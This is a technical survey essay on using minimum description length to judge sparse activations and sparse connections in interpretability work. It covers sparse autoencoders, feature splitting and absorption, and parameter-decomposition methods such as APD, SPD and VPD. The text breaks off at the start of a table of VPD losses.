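# Description length as a criterion for sparse activations and sparse connections in neural networks

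## What it means to describe a network in bits

Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the best explanation of a data set is the one that lets a sender transmit the data, explanation included, in the fewest bits. Statisticians developed the principle to decide how complicated a model a data set can support. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, use it to choose among the many ways of breaking a network into parts. They often prefer a sparse breakdown, in which few parts are active at a time or few connections join the parts. Description length lets them express both preferences in the same unit, bits.

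### Activations, weights and features

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons, that each do simple arithmetic. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations vary with the input.

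Many researchers study a layer's features rather than its individual neurons. A feature is a direction in the layer's activation space that represents one property of the input. Researchers look for features partly because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, the activations lie along its direction, which identifies it, but when all three are present in equal strength, they cancel, and the activations are the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore depends on few features being present at once.

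To undo this packing, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction for each nonzero entry, scaled by that entry's value. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and the average number of nonzero entries per input is the active count, or L0. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) explains that researchers rely on this count as a proxy for interpretability because ratings of how understandable a feature is are slow to collect and provide no gradient for training.

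Sparse activations and sparse connections are different properties, and a network can have either without the other. For example, a network with six light sensors feeding six hidden units has 36 possible connections. If each hidden unit responds to its own pattern of light and dark across all six sensors, it needs a weight from every sensor. All 36 connections are then present, but when a pattern appears, only the matching unit is active. If each hidden unit instead copies the brightness of a different sensor, six connections are enough and the other 30 weights are zero, but in daylight all six units are active.

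The pattern detector has sparse activations, meaning that few of its units are nonzero on a typical input. The copying network has sparse connections, meaning that few of its possible weights are nonzero. The pattern detector's activations on a given input therefore take less to describe than the copying network's, but the pattern detector's connections take more.

### Bits and two-part codes

One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so picking one of eight equally likely items takes three bits. More generally, if sender and receiver agree beforehand on how probable each message is, the best code uses −log2 p bits for a message of probability p, so more probable messages get shorter codewords. The average codeword length is the entropy, H = −Σ p log2 p, where the sum runs over all messages.

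Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the link between regularity and length with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and any code fixed before the tosses has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits. The third looks random but has about four 0s for every 1. A digit that is 1 with probability one fifth has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so a code built for that imbalance needs roughly 7,200 bits instead of 10,000. The code must be fixed beforehand because anyone who already knows a string can design a code that represents it with a single 1, and that saving would not show any regularity in the string.

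In practice the receiver rarely knows the regularity in advance, so the sender has to transmit that too. The result is a two-part code:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

The sender first describes a model and then describes the data with the model's help. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019), Jorma Rissanen introduced this two-part code in 1978, in the paper that coined the name MDL. For example, the data might be scattered points and the model a curve fitted to them. A straight line takes only two coefficients to send, but the points lie far from it, so the corrections are long. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and needs no corrections, but it takes as many coefficients as there are points. The total length is usually smallest for a curve between these extremes, which fits the points well but not perfectly.

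Once a model assigns probabilities to the data, the length of the second part is −log2 p, but the length of the first part, which describes the model itself, depends on the choice of code. Grünwald warns that the same model can be very long under one code and quite short under another, and that a careless choice makes the whole procedure arbitrary. For a neural network, someone has to decide how to encode a set of weights, a dictionary, or a wiring diagram before anyone can count its bits.

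### Precision and tolerance

Weights and activations are real numbers, and a real number can have endlessly many digits. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), met this difficulty with the errors a network makes: sending one exactly would take an infinite amount of information. They rounded the errors to a fine grid of width t. If both parties expect values scattered around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, much wider than t, a value x then costs about

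log2(σ/t) + 1.33 + 0.72 x²/σ² bits.

Halving the grid width adds one bit to every number sent, and values far from zero cost more than values near it.

The two-part code itself determines how fine the grid for a model's parameters should be. Extra digits lengthen the model and shorten the corrections, so a digit is worth adding only if it saves more bits than it adds. Grünwald finds that with n data points a spacing of around 1/√n is enough, or about ½ log2 n bits per parameter. A million data points would justify about ten bits per parameter. This rule still gives every parameter the same precision, which Hinton and van Camp called "a terrible waste of bits" because a network often works just as well when some of its weights are only roughly right.

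Precision is how finely the sender writes a number down, which is separate from how much of the data the receiver may lose. In MDL proper, the receiver recovers the (rounded) data exactly, because the second part of the message contains all the corrections. Explanations of networks are usually lossy. An SAE, for example, reconstructs activations imperfectly, and its description leaves out the error. The length of a lossy description means little by itself, because the shortest message is an empty one. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* describes the basic problem of communication as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately", and in the approximate case two lengths can be compared only after setting an error tolerance.

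Ayonrinde and colleagues define the minimum description length of a set of activations as the fewest bits in which any SAE with loss below a tolerance ε can describe them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, do much the same for explanations of whole networks. They reason that a statistician with noisy data cannot know how much of the misfit is noise, and so adds misfit and complexity into one total. Someone interpreting a network has the network itself, without noise, so they can set a required level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. Faithfulness here means that the explanation should match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. In both approaches a person chooses ε, and a different choice can change which SAE or explanation is selected.

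### The cost of saying which ones

Sparsity saves bits largely because identifying a few items out of many takes few bits. There are "n choose k" ways to pick k items out of n, so a code that treats them all as equally likely uses log2 (n choose k) bits. The receiver also has to know k. Grünwald and Roos give the complete code for a statistician choosing k useful variables out of n. It uses log2(n + 1) bits for k, which can be anything from 0 to n, and then log2 (n choose k) bits for the selection.

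If 5 units in a layer of 100 are active, there are 75,287,520 possible selections, so identifying the active units takes 26.2 bits. A list recording whether each unit is active would take 100 bits. Stating how many units are active adds 6.7 bits, unless the sender and receiver have already agreed on the number. With 50 units active, the selection alone takes 96.3 bits, almost as many as the list.

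For large n, a standard approximation to log2 (n choose k) is n × H(k/n), where H(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. For 5 out of 100 it gives 28.6 bits, which is somewhat too high. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives the next term of the expansion, which subtracts 2.5 bits here and brings the estimate to within a few hundredths of a bit of the true value.

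The formula is symmetric. Naming 95 active units out of 100 takes exactly as many bits as naming 5, because it amounts to naming the 5 inactive ones. The sparse case takes fewer bits overall because the value of each active unit must also be sent. Preferring a small k does not imply a belief about the world. Grünwald and Roos note that their code "induces sparsity", and add that those who use it are only hoping that a few variables will predict well enough.

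The same arithmetic applies to connections. Two layers of 100 units have 10,000 possible connections between them, and if 500 are present, specifying which ones takes about 2,860 bits, compared with 26 bits for a set of active units. But the connections stay fixed, so the sender describes them only once, while the active units must be described again for every input. After 110 inputs, describing the active units has taken more bits in total than describing the connections.

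### Two papers and two sets of costs

Counting bits in neural networks began in the early 1990s as two separate lines of work. Hinton and van Camp wanted to stop networks from memorising small training sets. They imagined a receiver who has the inputs but not the correct outputs. The sender transmits the weights, the receiver runs the network, and the sender then transmits the errors. If the bell-curve formula above is also used to encode the weights, the number of bits they need grows with their squares, which makes weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) a crude form of MDL. Hinton and van Camp listed limiting the number of connections as one way to keep information out of the weights, but they chose a different one. They represented each weight as a blurred range of values instead of a single number, and showed that more blur reduces the bits needed for the weight but increases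 the bits needed for the errors.

Hinton and van Camp tested this on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. On a scale where always guessing the average scores 1, the network's error on new molecules was 0.286, compared with 0.967 when training did not count the description length of the weights and 0.317 with well-tuned weight decay. However, the shortest description they found belonged to a network that ignored its inputs and guessed the average. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of coding weights. To reach the useful network instead, they counted only 5 percent of the weights' description length at first and raised that share in stages.

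A year later, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, Hinton and Zemel studied autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a hidden code and reconstruct the input from it. Here the receiver doesn't have the inputs, so the sender must transmit the hidden activities. Hinton and Zemel divided the total description length into the bits for the hidden code, the bits for correcting the reconstruction, and the bits for the weights, which are sent only once. They then left out the weights, assuming there was enough data to make their share of the total negligible.

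The worked example uses 200 small images of curves, each 8 by 12 pixels. A network with 24 hidden units that used one unit per image needed 4 bits per image for the code and 36 for the corrections. Arranging the 24 units in four groups and using one unit from each raised the code to about 7 bits and lowered the corrections to 18, for a total of about 25 bits instead of 40. Even in this early case, the sparsest code did not give the shortest description. These totals leave out the bits needed to describe the weights, which are harder to ignore. Connecting 24 units to 96 pixels takes 2,304 weights, and even at one bit each, spread over 200 images, they would add more than 11 bits per image. The comparison still holds because both networks have the same number of weights, but it might not hold between dictionaries of different sizes.

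Hinton and van Camp counted the bits needed to describe the weights. They did not count bits for the hidden activities, which the receiver could compute, or for the wiring diagram, which was fixed beforehand. Hinton and Zemel counted bits for the activities but not for the weights. Interpretability research has inherited both approaches. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits needed to identify the active dictionary entries and give their values, while Gauderis and colleagues propose adding the description length of the wiring to that of the components. If sparse activations and sparse connections both save bits, can a single count determine how much of each is desirable?

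## The view that activations should be described briefly

Researchers usually compare SAEs by two numbers, the reconstruction error and the active count. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the active count is a stand-in for a more general quantity, the length of a message. They treat an SAE's output as a message that explains a layer's activations to someone else, and they look for the shortest message that is accurate enough. Having few active entries helps keep the message short, but other things affect its length too.

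The argument is most persuasive where the active count gives an absurd answer. Suppose a researcher keeps enlarging the dictionary and, among SAEs with the same error, always picks the one with the fewest active entries. The search ends at a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation vector in the data set. Only one entry is active for each input, so no SAE can have a better active count, but the dictionary is a copy of the data and doesn't show what any two inputs have in common. Unlike the active count, description length gives a reason to stop earlier, because specifying one entry in an enormous dictionary takes many bits.

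### The length of an SAE's message

To describe the activations for one token (a word or part of a word), the sender transmits the SAE's nonzero entries. The receiver also needs the decoder, but Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out of their calculations, as Hinton and Zemel left out their network's weights, on the assumption that the data set is large. The rest of the message takes at most about

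L0 × (B + log2 D) bits per token.

Here D is the number of entries in the dictionary, L0 is the number of active entries, and each active entry takes log2 D bits to identify and B bits to give its value. If D and B are fixed, the message length is proportional to L0, so the sparsest SAE also has the shortest description. But a lower L0 at the same error usually requires a larger dictionary, and each doubling of D adds one bit for every active entry.

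Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A public SAE for its eighth layer has 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on an average token. Each active entry takes 7 bits for its value and 14.6 to identify it, so the whole message takes 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so identifying one sequence takes 128 × 15.6, or 1,999 bits.

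For this last case, the paper reports a total of 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999. But its formula adds the two terms, which gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. With this correction, the SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but the giant dictionary takes fewer bits than the raw activations instead of more.

A larger problem with the comparison to raw activations, which Ayonrinde and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that the SAE reproduces only 93 percent of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are meant to lose nothing. If the receiver can tolerate a 7 percent error, the raw activations do not need 7 bits each. Conveying a normally distributed value with variance σ² at a mean squared error of δ takes at least ½ log2(σ²/δ) bits, which is 1.92 bits when δ is 7 percent of σ². For 768 activations that comes to 1,473 bits, and an ideal code would need fewer if the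 activations are correlated or some vary more than others. Nearly all of the gap between 5,376 and 1,405 bits therefore comes from sending the raw activations more precisely than the SAE reproduces them.

The SAE's message could be shorter as well. The formula identifies the 65 active entries one after another, as if their order mattered. Identifying them as an unordered set takes 647 bits instead of 950, which lowers the total to about 1,102. Giving shorter codes to entries that are active more often would lower it further. These figures show that a typical SAE is a reasonable compressor, but not whether, or how much, it saves at equal error.

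### Choosing an SAE for handwritten digits

In an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues first set a tolerance, a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They then trained SAEs with various dictionary sizes and numbers of active features to reach that error. To decide how precisely to send the values, they rounded them more and more coarsely until the error changed noticeably. Rounding to about 5 bits per nonzero value changed the error by roughly 0.0001, no more than it already varied from one SAE to another.

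They then replaced the upper bound with a more exact count. For each dictionary entry, they recorded how often each rounded value occurred, including zero, and computed the entropy of that distribution. The sum of the entropies is the average number of bits per image, so an entry that is almost always zero adds very little. By this criterion, the best SAE is the one with the smallest sum.

All the SAEs were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of images and set the rest to zero. Those with small dictionaries and many active entries had long descriptions, mostly because encoding the values of the active entries took many bits. Their features looked like small fragments that could belong to almost any digit, or like diffuse patterns covering the whole image. Those with very large dictionaries and few active entries also had long descriptions, because identifying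 the active entries took more bits. Their features looked like whole digits copied from the data set. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

The experiment shows that the description can be shortest at a moderate number of active features, which a search for the lowest L0 would have missed. It is weaker evidence that the features at that point are the right ones, because Ayonrinde and colleagues judged them by looking at a sample, and the SAEs described images, not the internal activations of a network that processes the images. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it requires training a range of SAEs before choosing one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training objective, but leave that to later work.

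### Splitting one feature into several

Larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits reveal a real distinction, but others waste entries, as in Ayonrinde and colleagues' example of dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. A dictionary chosen because few of its features are active at once will tend to contain splits whether or not they are useful.

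The toy model has two features, A and B, each either on or off. An unsplit dictionary has one entry for each feature and activates both entries when A and B occur together. A split dictionary has three entries, for A alone, B alone, and both together, so at most one is active. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. The split dictionary always has the lower average active count, because it uses one entry instead of two when A and B occur together.

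Suppose that A and B are each on 10 percent of the time, independently. The unsplit dictionary takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per input. The split dictionary has entries for A alone, B alone, and both together, which are on with probabilities 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and their entropies add up to 0.954 bits. Splitting therefore lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but makes the description longer. If A and B instead occur together 8 percent of the time, the probabilities become 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08, and the split dictionary takes only 0.685 bits, while the unsplit one still takes 0.938. The two dictionaries take the same number of bits when A and B occur together about 2.5 percent of the time, which is two and a half times as often as chance would produce. Minimizing description length favors splitting only above that rate, whereas minimizing L0 always favors it.

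The same arithmetic can favour entries that mix concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, also describe a sender and a receiver, but measure the length of the message by L0 alone. In their simplest example, an SAE has two entries to represent three concepts. Replacing an entry for concept j with an entry for i and j combined lowers the error exactly when i is present in more than half of the cases where j is. This can happen even if the two are uncorrelated, provided i is common enough. Under their assumptions, whenever the best SAE of a given L0 mixes concepts, an SAE with one concept per entry must use more active entries or have a larger error. Counting bits instead of active entries would not remove the advantage of mixing, because in the toy model above, the combined entry for A and B also shortens the description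 once they occur together often enough.

### Animals and birds

Brevity and sparsity conflict more sharply when one concept includes another. Every bird is an animal, so a feature for animals should be on whenever a feature for birds is. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that a conventional SAE instead tends to have one entry for birds and another for all other animals. At most one of them is active, so L0 equals p_A, the probability of an animal. The alternative is a hierarchical code, which first sends whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. Its description length is H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B/p_A), where p_B is the probability of a bird.

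If 10 percent of inputs contain an animal and half of those contain a bird, the conventional dictionary takes 0.573 bits and the hierarchical one takes 0.569. The expected number of active entries rises from 0.10 to 0.15, because birds now activate two entries. (The paper gives the hierarchical L0 as p_A plus the conditional probability of a bird given an animal, which would be 0.60 here, but the expected count is p_A + p_B.) For features that are only on or off, the hierarchical code is never longer than the conventional one, but a sparsity criterion would never select it.

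The saving in this example is less than one percent, and it shrinks as the features become rarer. It also disappears if the code must send the features' strengths. At 7 bits per value, the hierarchical code's extra 0.05 active entries per input take 0.35 bits, nearly a hundred times what the hierarchy saves. The extra value is worth sending only if it conveys something that a single number cannot, for instance if the bird feature's strength varies independently of the animal feature's. The toy example shows that L0 and description length can rank two dictionaries differently, but not that hierarchies would save many bits in real SAEs.

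The conventional dictionary's behaviour occurs in language models. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on inputs where a more specific one is active, as when the animal entry stays at zero for birds. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) attributes this to optimising for sparsity when features form a hierarchy. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) derives a threshold for a related collapse, in which one shared direction replaces a parent concept and its children. Suppose training adds a penalty λ for each active entry. Representing k active children separately adds a penalty of kλ, while using the shared direction adds a penalty of λ and an error of α²k, where α measures how much the children differ from what they share. The shared direction therefore gives a lower total when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). Zhang then examined SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open language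 model, using families of related words. The gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 in two layers on held-out families.

Several groups have since built hierarchical SAEs for language models. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a small general SAE with many specialised ones, only a few of which are active on a given input. For example, a top-level feature might indicate that the input is about a dog, and its specialised SAE would represent the breed. The design was inspired by the geometry of concepts in language models rather than by description length.

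Earlier methods identified a parent and child feature by checking that the child was active only when the parent was, but *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that some pairs pass this check even though their meanings are unrelated. Such a pair would shorten the hierarchical code just as much as animals and birds do, because the saving depends only on when the features are active. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the features' directions to fit together to represent the child concept.

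### Understanding features one at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues do not think that the shortest code is automatically a good explanation. A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress activations further than an SAE can, but someone trying to understand one number in its code might have to know all the others. With 25,000 features there are already more than 312 million pairs to consider. They therefore require what they call independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active features together is approximately the sum of the explanations of each:

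e(z1 + z2 + …) ≈ e(z1) + e(z2) + …

For an explanation in words, adding can mean joining descriptions, so that "big", "blue" and "ball" make "big blue ball". An ordinary SAE decoder meets the condition for activations, because each active feature adds its own direction regardless of the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow trees of features, arguing that people can understand each tree as a unit.

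If features must be understandable separately, the description length of a set of features is the sum of their separate lengths. The splitting example depends on this rule. The split and unsplit dictionaries represent the same four possibilities: neither feature, A alone, B alone, or both. A code that used the relations between entries would therefore take the same number of bits for either dictionary, 0.938 when A and B are independent and 0.680 when they coincide 8 percent of the time. The split dictionary takes more bits in the independent case only because separate coding doesn't use the fact that no two of its three entries ever occur together. The preference for one dictionary over the other therefore depends on both brevity and separate coding.

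It is also doubtful that SAE features meet the condition in the sense that matters. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, cite splitting and absorption as evidence that a feature's meaning depends on which other features are active. For example, the absence of the animal entry in the conventional dictionary means "no animal" only if the bird entry is absent too. So the explanations don't add up, even though the directions do. The effects of features on the rest of the network need not add up either. For example, a later unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 0 when a or b alone is 1, but outputs 1 when both are.

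Dooms and colleagues respond by changing the features. Each feature in their autoencoder is a quadratic function of the activations, and adding two such functions gives another whose coefficients are the sums of the originals. They argue that MDL needs features like these, whose complexity is well defined without reference to data. They report lower reconstruction error on language models, but this does not test the argument about description length, which remains a motivation for the design.

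### When two explanations tie

If one SAE has lower error and another has lower L0 (fewer active latents), the two scores do not determine which is better. Fixing an error tolerance and counting the bits needed to describe the activations within that tolerance gives a single ranking.

A subtler problem arises within a single dictionary. Suppose it contains the directions f1, f2 and f3 = f2 − 3f1. The activation vector f1 + f2 then has two descriptions. One uses f1 and f2 at strength 1, and the other uses f1 at strength 4 and f3 at strength 1, since 4f1 + (f2 − 3f1) = f1 + f2. Both have two active entries and no error, so they score equally well. But if a person or another language model has labelled each feature in words, the two descriptions may lead to quite different accounts of the same activations. On this argument, standard SAEs are incoherent as explanations, because the criteria for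 a good description do not determine a unique description.

In practice, researchers use whichever description the encoder produces, but a different encoder trained for the same dictionary might produce the other. Description length gives a reason to choose between them. If f1 has strength 1 half the time it is active and strength 4 one time in sixteen, sending a strength of 1 takes 1 bit and sending a strength of 4 takes 4 bits. The description with f1 and f2 is therefore shorter unless f3 takes at least 3 fewer bits to send than f2.

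This is an advantage over counting active entries, but the choice still depends on the encoder. The probabilities of the different strengths come from recording an encoder's outputs on many inputs. If that encoder often used f1 at strength 4, that strength would be common and so take few bits to send. Making the choice independent of the encoder would require comparing the total description lengths that different encoders achieve over the whole data set, and even then two encoders could tie.

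### Later tests of the criterion

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs, Pearce, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest later use of description length to rank SAEs, applying it to a vision model. It replaces single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on together. For example, a block of neighbouring directions can represent a curve's orientation as a position on a circle, where an ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for each range of angles. To send a block code, the sender identifies the active blocks and gives a coordinate for each direction inside them. Fel and colleagues also count the bits for correcting the remaining error and a share of the bits for the dictionary, both of which Ayonrinde and colleagues left out.

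Fel and colleagues chose the tolerance by degrading the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and checking how well simple classifiers could still use them. Recognising and outlining objects hardly suffered when 20 percent of the variance was lost, but estimating depth required keeping about 90 percent. At the 20 percent tolerance, the main version of their method gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions, and these were shorter than the descriptions from an ordinary SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. Description length changed little near the best block size, and another version did best with blocks of one to three, so they rely on the general advantage of blocks and not on an exact size.

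They attribute much of the advantage to needing fewer bits to identify what is active. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks, each with three directions, takes 164 bits, whereas choosing the same number of directions separately, 48 of 24,576, takes 497. But their main comparison changes the size of each block while holding the number of blocks and of active blocks constant, with an ordinary SAE as the case of one direction per block. Identifying the active blocks therefore takes the same number of bits at every block size. In that comparison, the larger blocks must give shorter descriptions because their extra directions save more bits on the remaining error than it takes to send the extra coordinates and the larger dictionary.

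For language models, the evidence on how sparse an SAE should be comes mostly from measures other than description length. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct L0 for a given model and data set. In their experiments, an SAE with too few active entries mixed correlated features to reduce its error, and one with too many also mixed features. Their proposed measure found the correct L0 in toy models, where the true features are known. On language models, its results agreed with a test of how well individual SAE features detect known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

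This supports the claim that SAEs can be too sparse, but for a different reason. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the features are wrong, while Ayonrinde and colleagues object that the message is long. The two criteria could select different L0s, and computing description lengths for the language-model SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* would directly test whether they do.

Mencattini and colleagues tested their theory on SAEs for Google's Gemma language model by checking whether existing interpretability scores behave as it predicts. According to the theory, if one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, its features should mix more concepts. In 89 percent of such pairs, a score based on another language model's explanations of the features gave the opposite result. Mencattini and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is unreliable. However, their theorem concerns the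 least mixing possible at a given L0 and error. A trained SAE may mix concepts more than this minimum, so the result could also reflect how the SAEs were trained.

### What the message leaves out

Even a perfect code for a layer's activations would not describe how the network computes them. If two networks with different weights produced the same activations in a layer on every input, the same SAE would work for both, with the same description length. An SAE for the next layer would need a separate message, even though the network computes that layer's activations from the first layer's. The receiver could reconstruct both layers' activations without learning how any feature in one layer contributes to a feature in the other.

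The omission also affects the claim that the code is brief. If the receiver has GPT-2's weights and the text so far, the sender needs at most 15.6 bits to identify the next token, and the receiver can then run the network to recover every layer's activations exactly. The SAE takes 1,405 bits to convey one layer approximately. The weights would also have to be sent once, but the assumption Ayonrinde and colleagues use to leave out the decoder would also justify leaving out the weights. The token doesn't explain the activations, so the SAE's longer message has to be justified by what a person can learn from it. Ayonrinde and colleagues aim only to describe the network's representations, and their code is reasonable for that purpose. Describing the computation would require a code that also covers the weights, or at least those that matter on a given input.

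## The view that the parameters used on each input should be described briefly

A network does not use all of its weights on any single input. For example, when a unit outputs zero, the weights leading out of it have no effect. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose splitting the weights into parts and describing only the parts used on each input, with the split chosen to make this description as short as possible on average. They start from the weights because these, unlike the activations, carry out the computation.

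Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be spread across many neurons in several layers and may also help store other facts. Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight, nevertheless implements this fact. Removing that vector from the weights should change the output on inputs that depend on the fact and on no others. They call such a vector a mechanism.

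Starting from the weights could also prevent feature splitting. Researchers often approximate a layer with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the layer's output from its input. Even if the layer only applies a linear map in d dimensions, a larger transcoder can always split the features further. Braun and colleagues argue that if the parts must instead add up to the layer's own weights, one d-dimensional part is enough and more parts bring no advantage.

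### Faithful, minimal and simple

Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. It treats all the network's weights as one long vector and looks for C vectors, called parameter components, that are faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful means only that the components add up to the original weights. Minimal means that as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Simple means that each component involves as little computational machinery as possible. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component, which would be faithful and minimal but explain nothing.

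To train the components, APD first runs the network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, which is called the component's attribution. APD then adds up only the k components with the largest attributions, runs the network again with just those weights, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's output. Two further penalties keep the sum of all components close to the original weights and the active components simple.

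In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, the podcast host Filan asked Sharkey, one of the method's developers, why it minimises the number of components used on each input rather than the total. A decomposition might use components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another, when the same three could have served for both. Sharkey expected training over many inputs to favour shared components. Filan suggested that this would work only if the network itself contained shared parts, and Sharkey broadly agreed, though he was undecided about whether networks have one true decomposition or only better and worse descriptions. Description length does little to favour a smaller total, because doubling the total number of components adds only one bit to the label of each active one.

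### Rank and the length of the message

APD measures simplicity by rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it. The output of a rank-one matrix always lies along one direction, and its size is proportional to the input's component along one input direction. A rank-one matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns can be described with 3,840 numbers instead of 2,359,296. All its entries may still be nonzero, so low rank does not imply few connections.

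Braun and colleagues derive their penalties from a message about which components the network used. If every component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer, the sender can name each active component in log2 C bits and give its attribution in α bits. This is the SAE formula with attributions in place of activation values. Now suppose two rank-one pieces are always active together. Listed separately, they take 2 log2 C + 2α bits, but as one component of rank two they take only log2 C + 2α. Allowing such mergers gives a description length for input x of

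L(x) = Σ (log2 C + α × rank),

where the sum runs over the components active on x, and the rank of a component is its total over all the network's matrices. The value of α determines how finely the network is divided. At α = 0, everything merges into one component, the original network. As α grows, only pieces that are almost always active together are worth merging, and in the limit every component has rank one.

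A reader soon objected to this derivation in an online discussion of the paper, pointing out that each component has a single attribution, which should take α bits whatever the component's rank. One of the developers replied that the sender was supposed to report the attribution of every rank-one piece, but conceded that this part of the argument was unsatisfying. A receiver who only needs to know which components to switch on has no use for the separate attributions, so the sender could add them up first. The developer wondered whether the receiver might instead be studying how the network reached its outputs, but did not settle on an answer. The 2025 argument therefore shows why using few components saves bits, but not why their rank should count.

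Rank has other weaknesses as a measure of simplicity. A component that implements a computation across two layers may have a higher rank than one that does the same computation in a single layer. Braun and colleagues regard this as a flaw because they want to describe the algorithm, not the architecture. Sharkey told Filan that the team was "not fully happy" with the measure. Rank is also an integer, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. APD instead raises the singular values of each matrix, which are the sizes of its rank-one pieces, to a power that favours a few large pieces over many small ones, and penalises the result.

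### From APD to random masks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks for which they believed they knew the correct decomposition. One network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and APD found components that each largely matched one function. But the result depended on k, the number of components allowed per input. Inputs used one function on average. When k averaged 1.28, APD spread some functions over several components. More components combined two functions when k was 1.

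*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced most of this procedure. APD's components each took as much memory as the whole network, so the new method, SPD, uses subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. It drops k and the gradient attributions, which can be poor estimates of what happens when a component is removed. Instead, small trained networks predict how important each subcomponent is on an input, and SPD tests the predictions by turning the unimportant subcomponents down by random amounts. On the network with 50 neurons, APD had split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 pieces, one for each function, but SPD found a single block of rank 50 that the network used as a whole. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD's result was wrong because k was badly chosen.

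### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with a method called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as

W = u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent that reads from direction v and writes to direction u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition. The leftover Δ contains whatever the subcomponents don't capture, so the subcomponents and Δ add up exactly to the original weights.

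A second network then takes the model's activations as input and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay fully on, and a value of 0 means that it should be possible to remove any part of it without changing the output. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give for the second network imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. These parameters add nothing to the description length, because only the sender needs the second network, and the receiver gets just the list of important subcomponents.

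To check the list, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, while one with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The leftover Δ always has importance 0. VPD chooses r in two ways. It draws some values at random, and it finds others by gradient ascent, searching for the combination that changes the model's output the most. Random masks alone were not enough, because decompositions trained with them could look good on average while some combinations of masks made the output worse than random.

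VPD measures the change in output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the next token with the altered model's probabilities instead of the original's (or extra nats, units of 1.44 bits, if the logarithms are natural). Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
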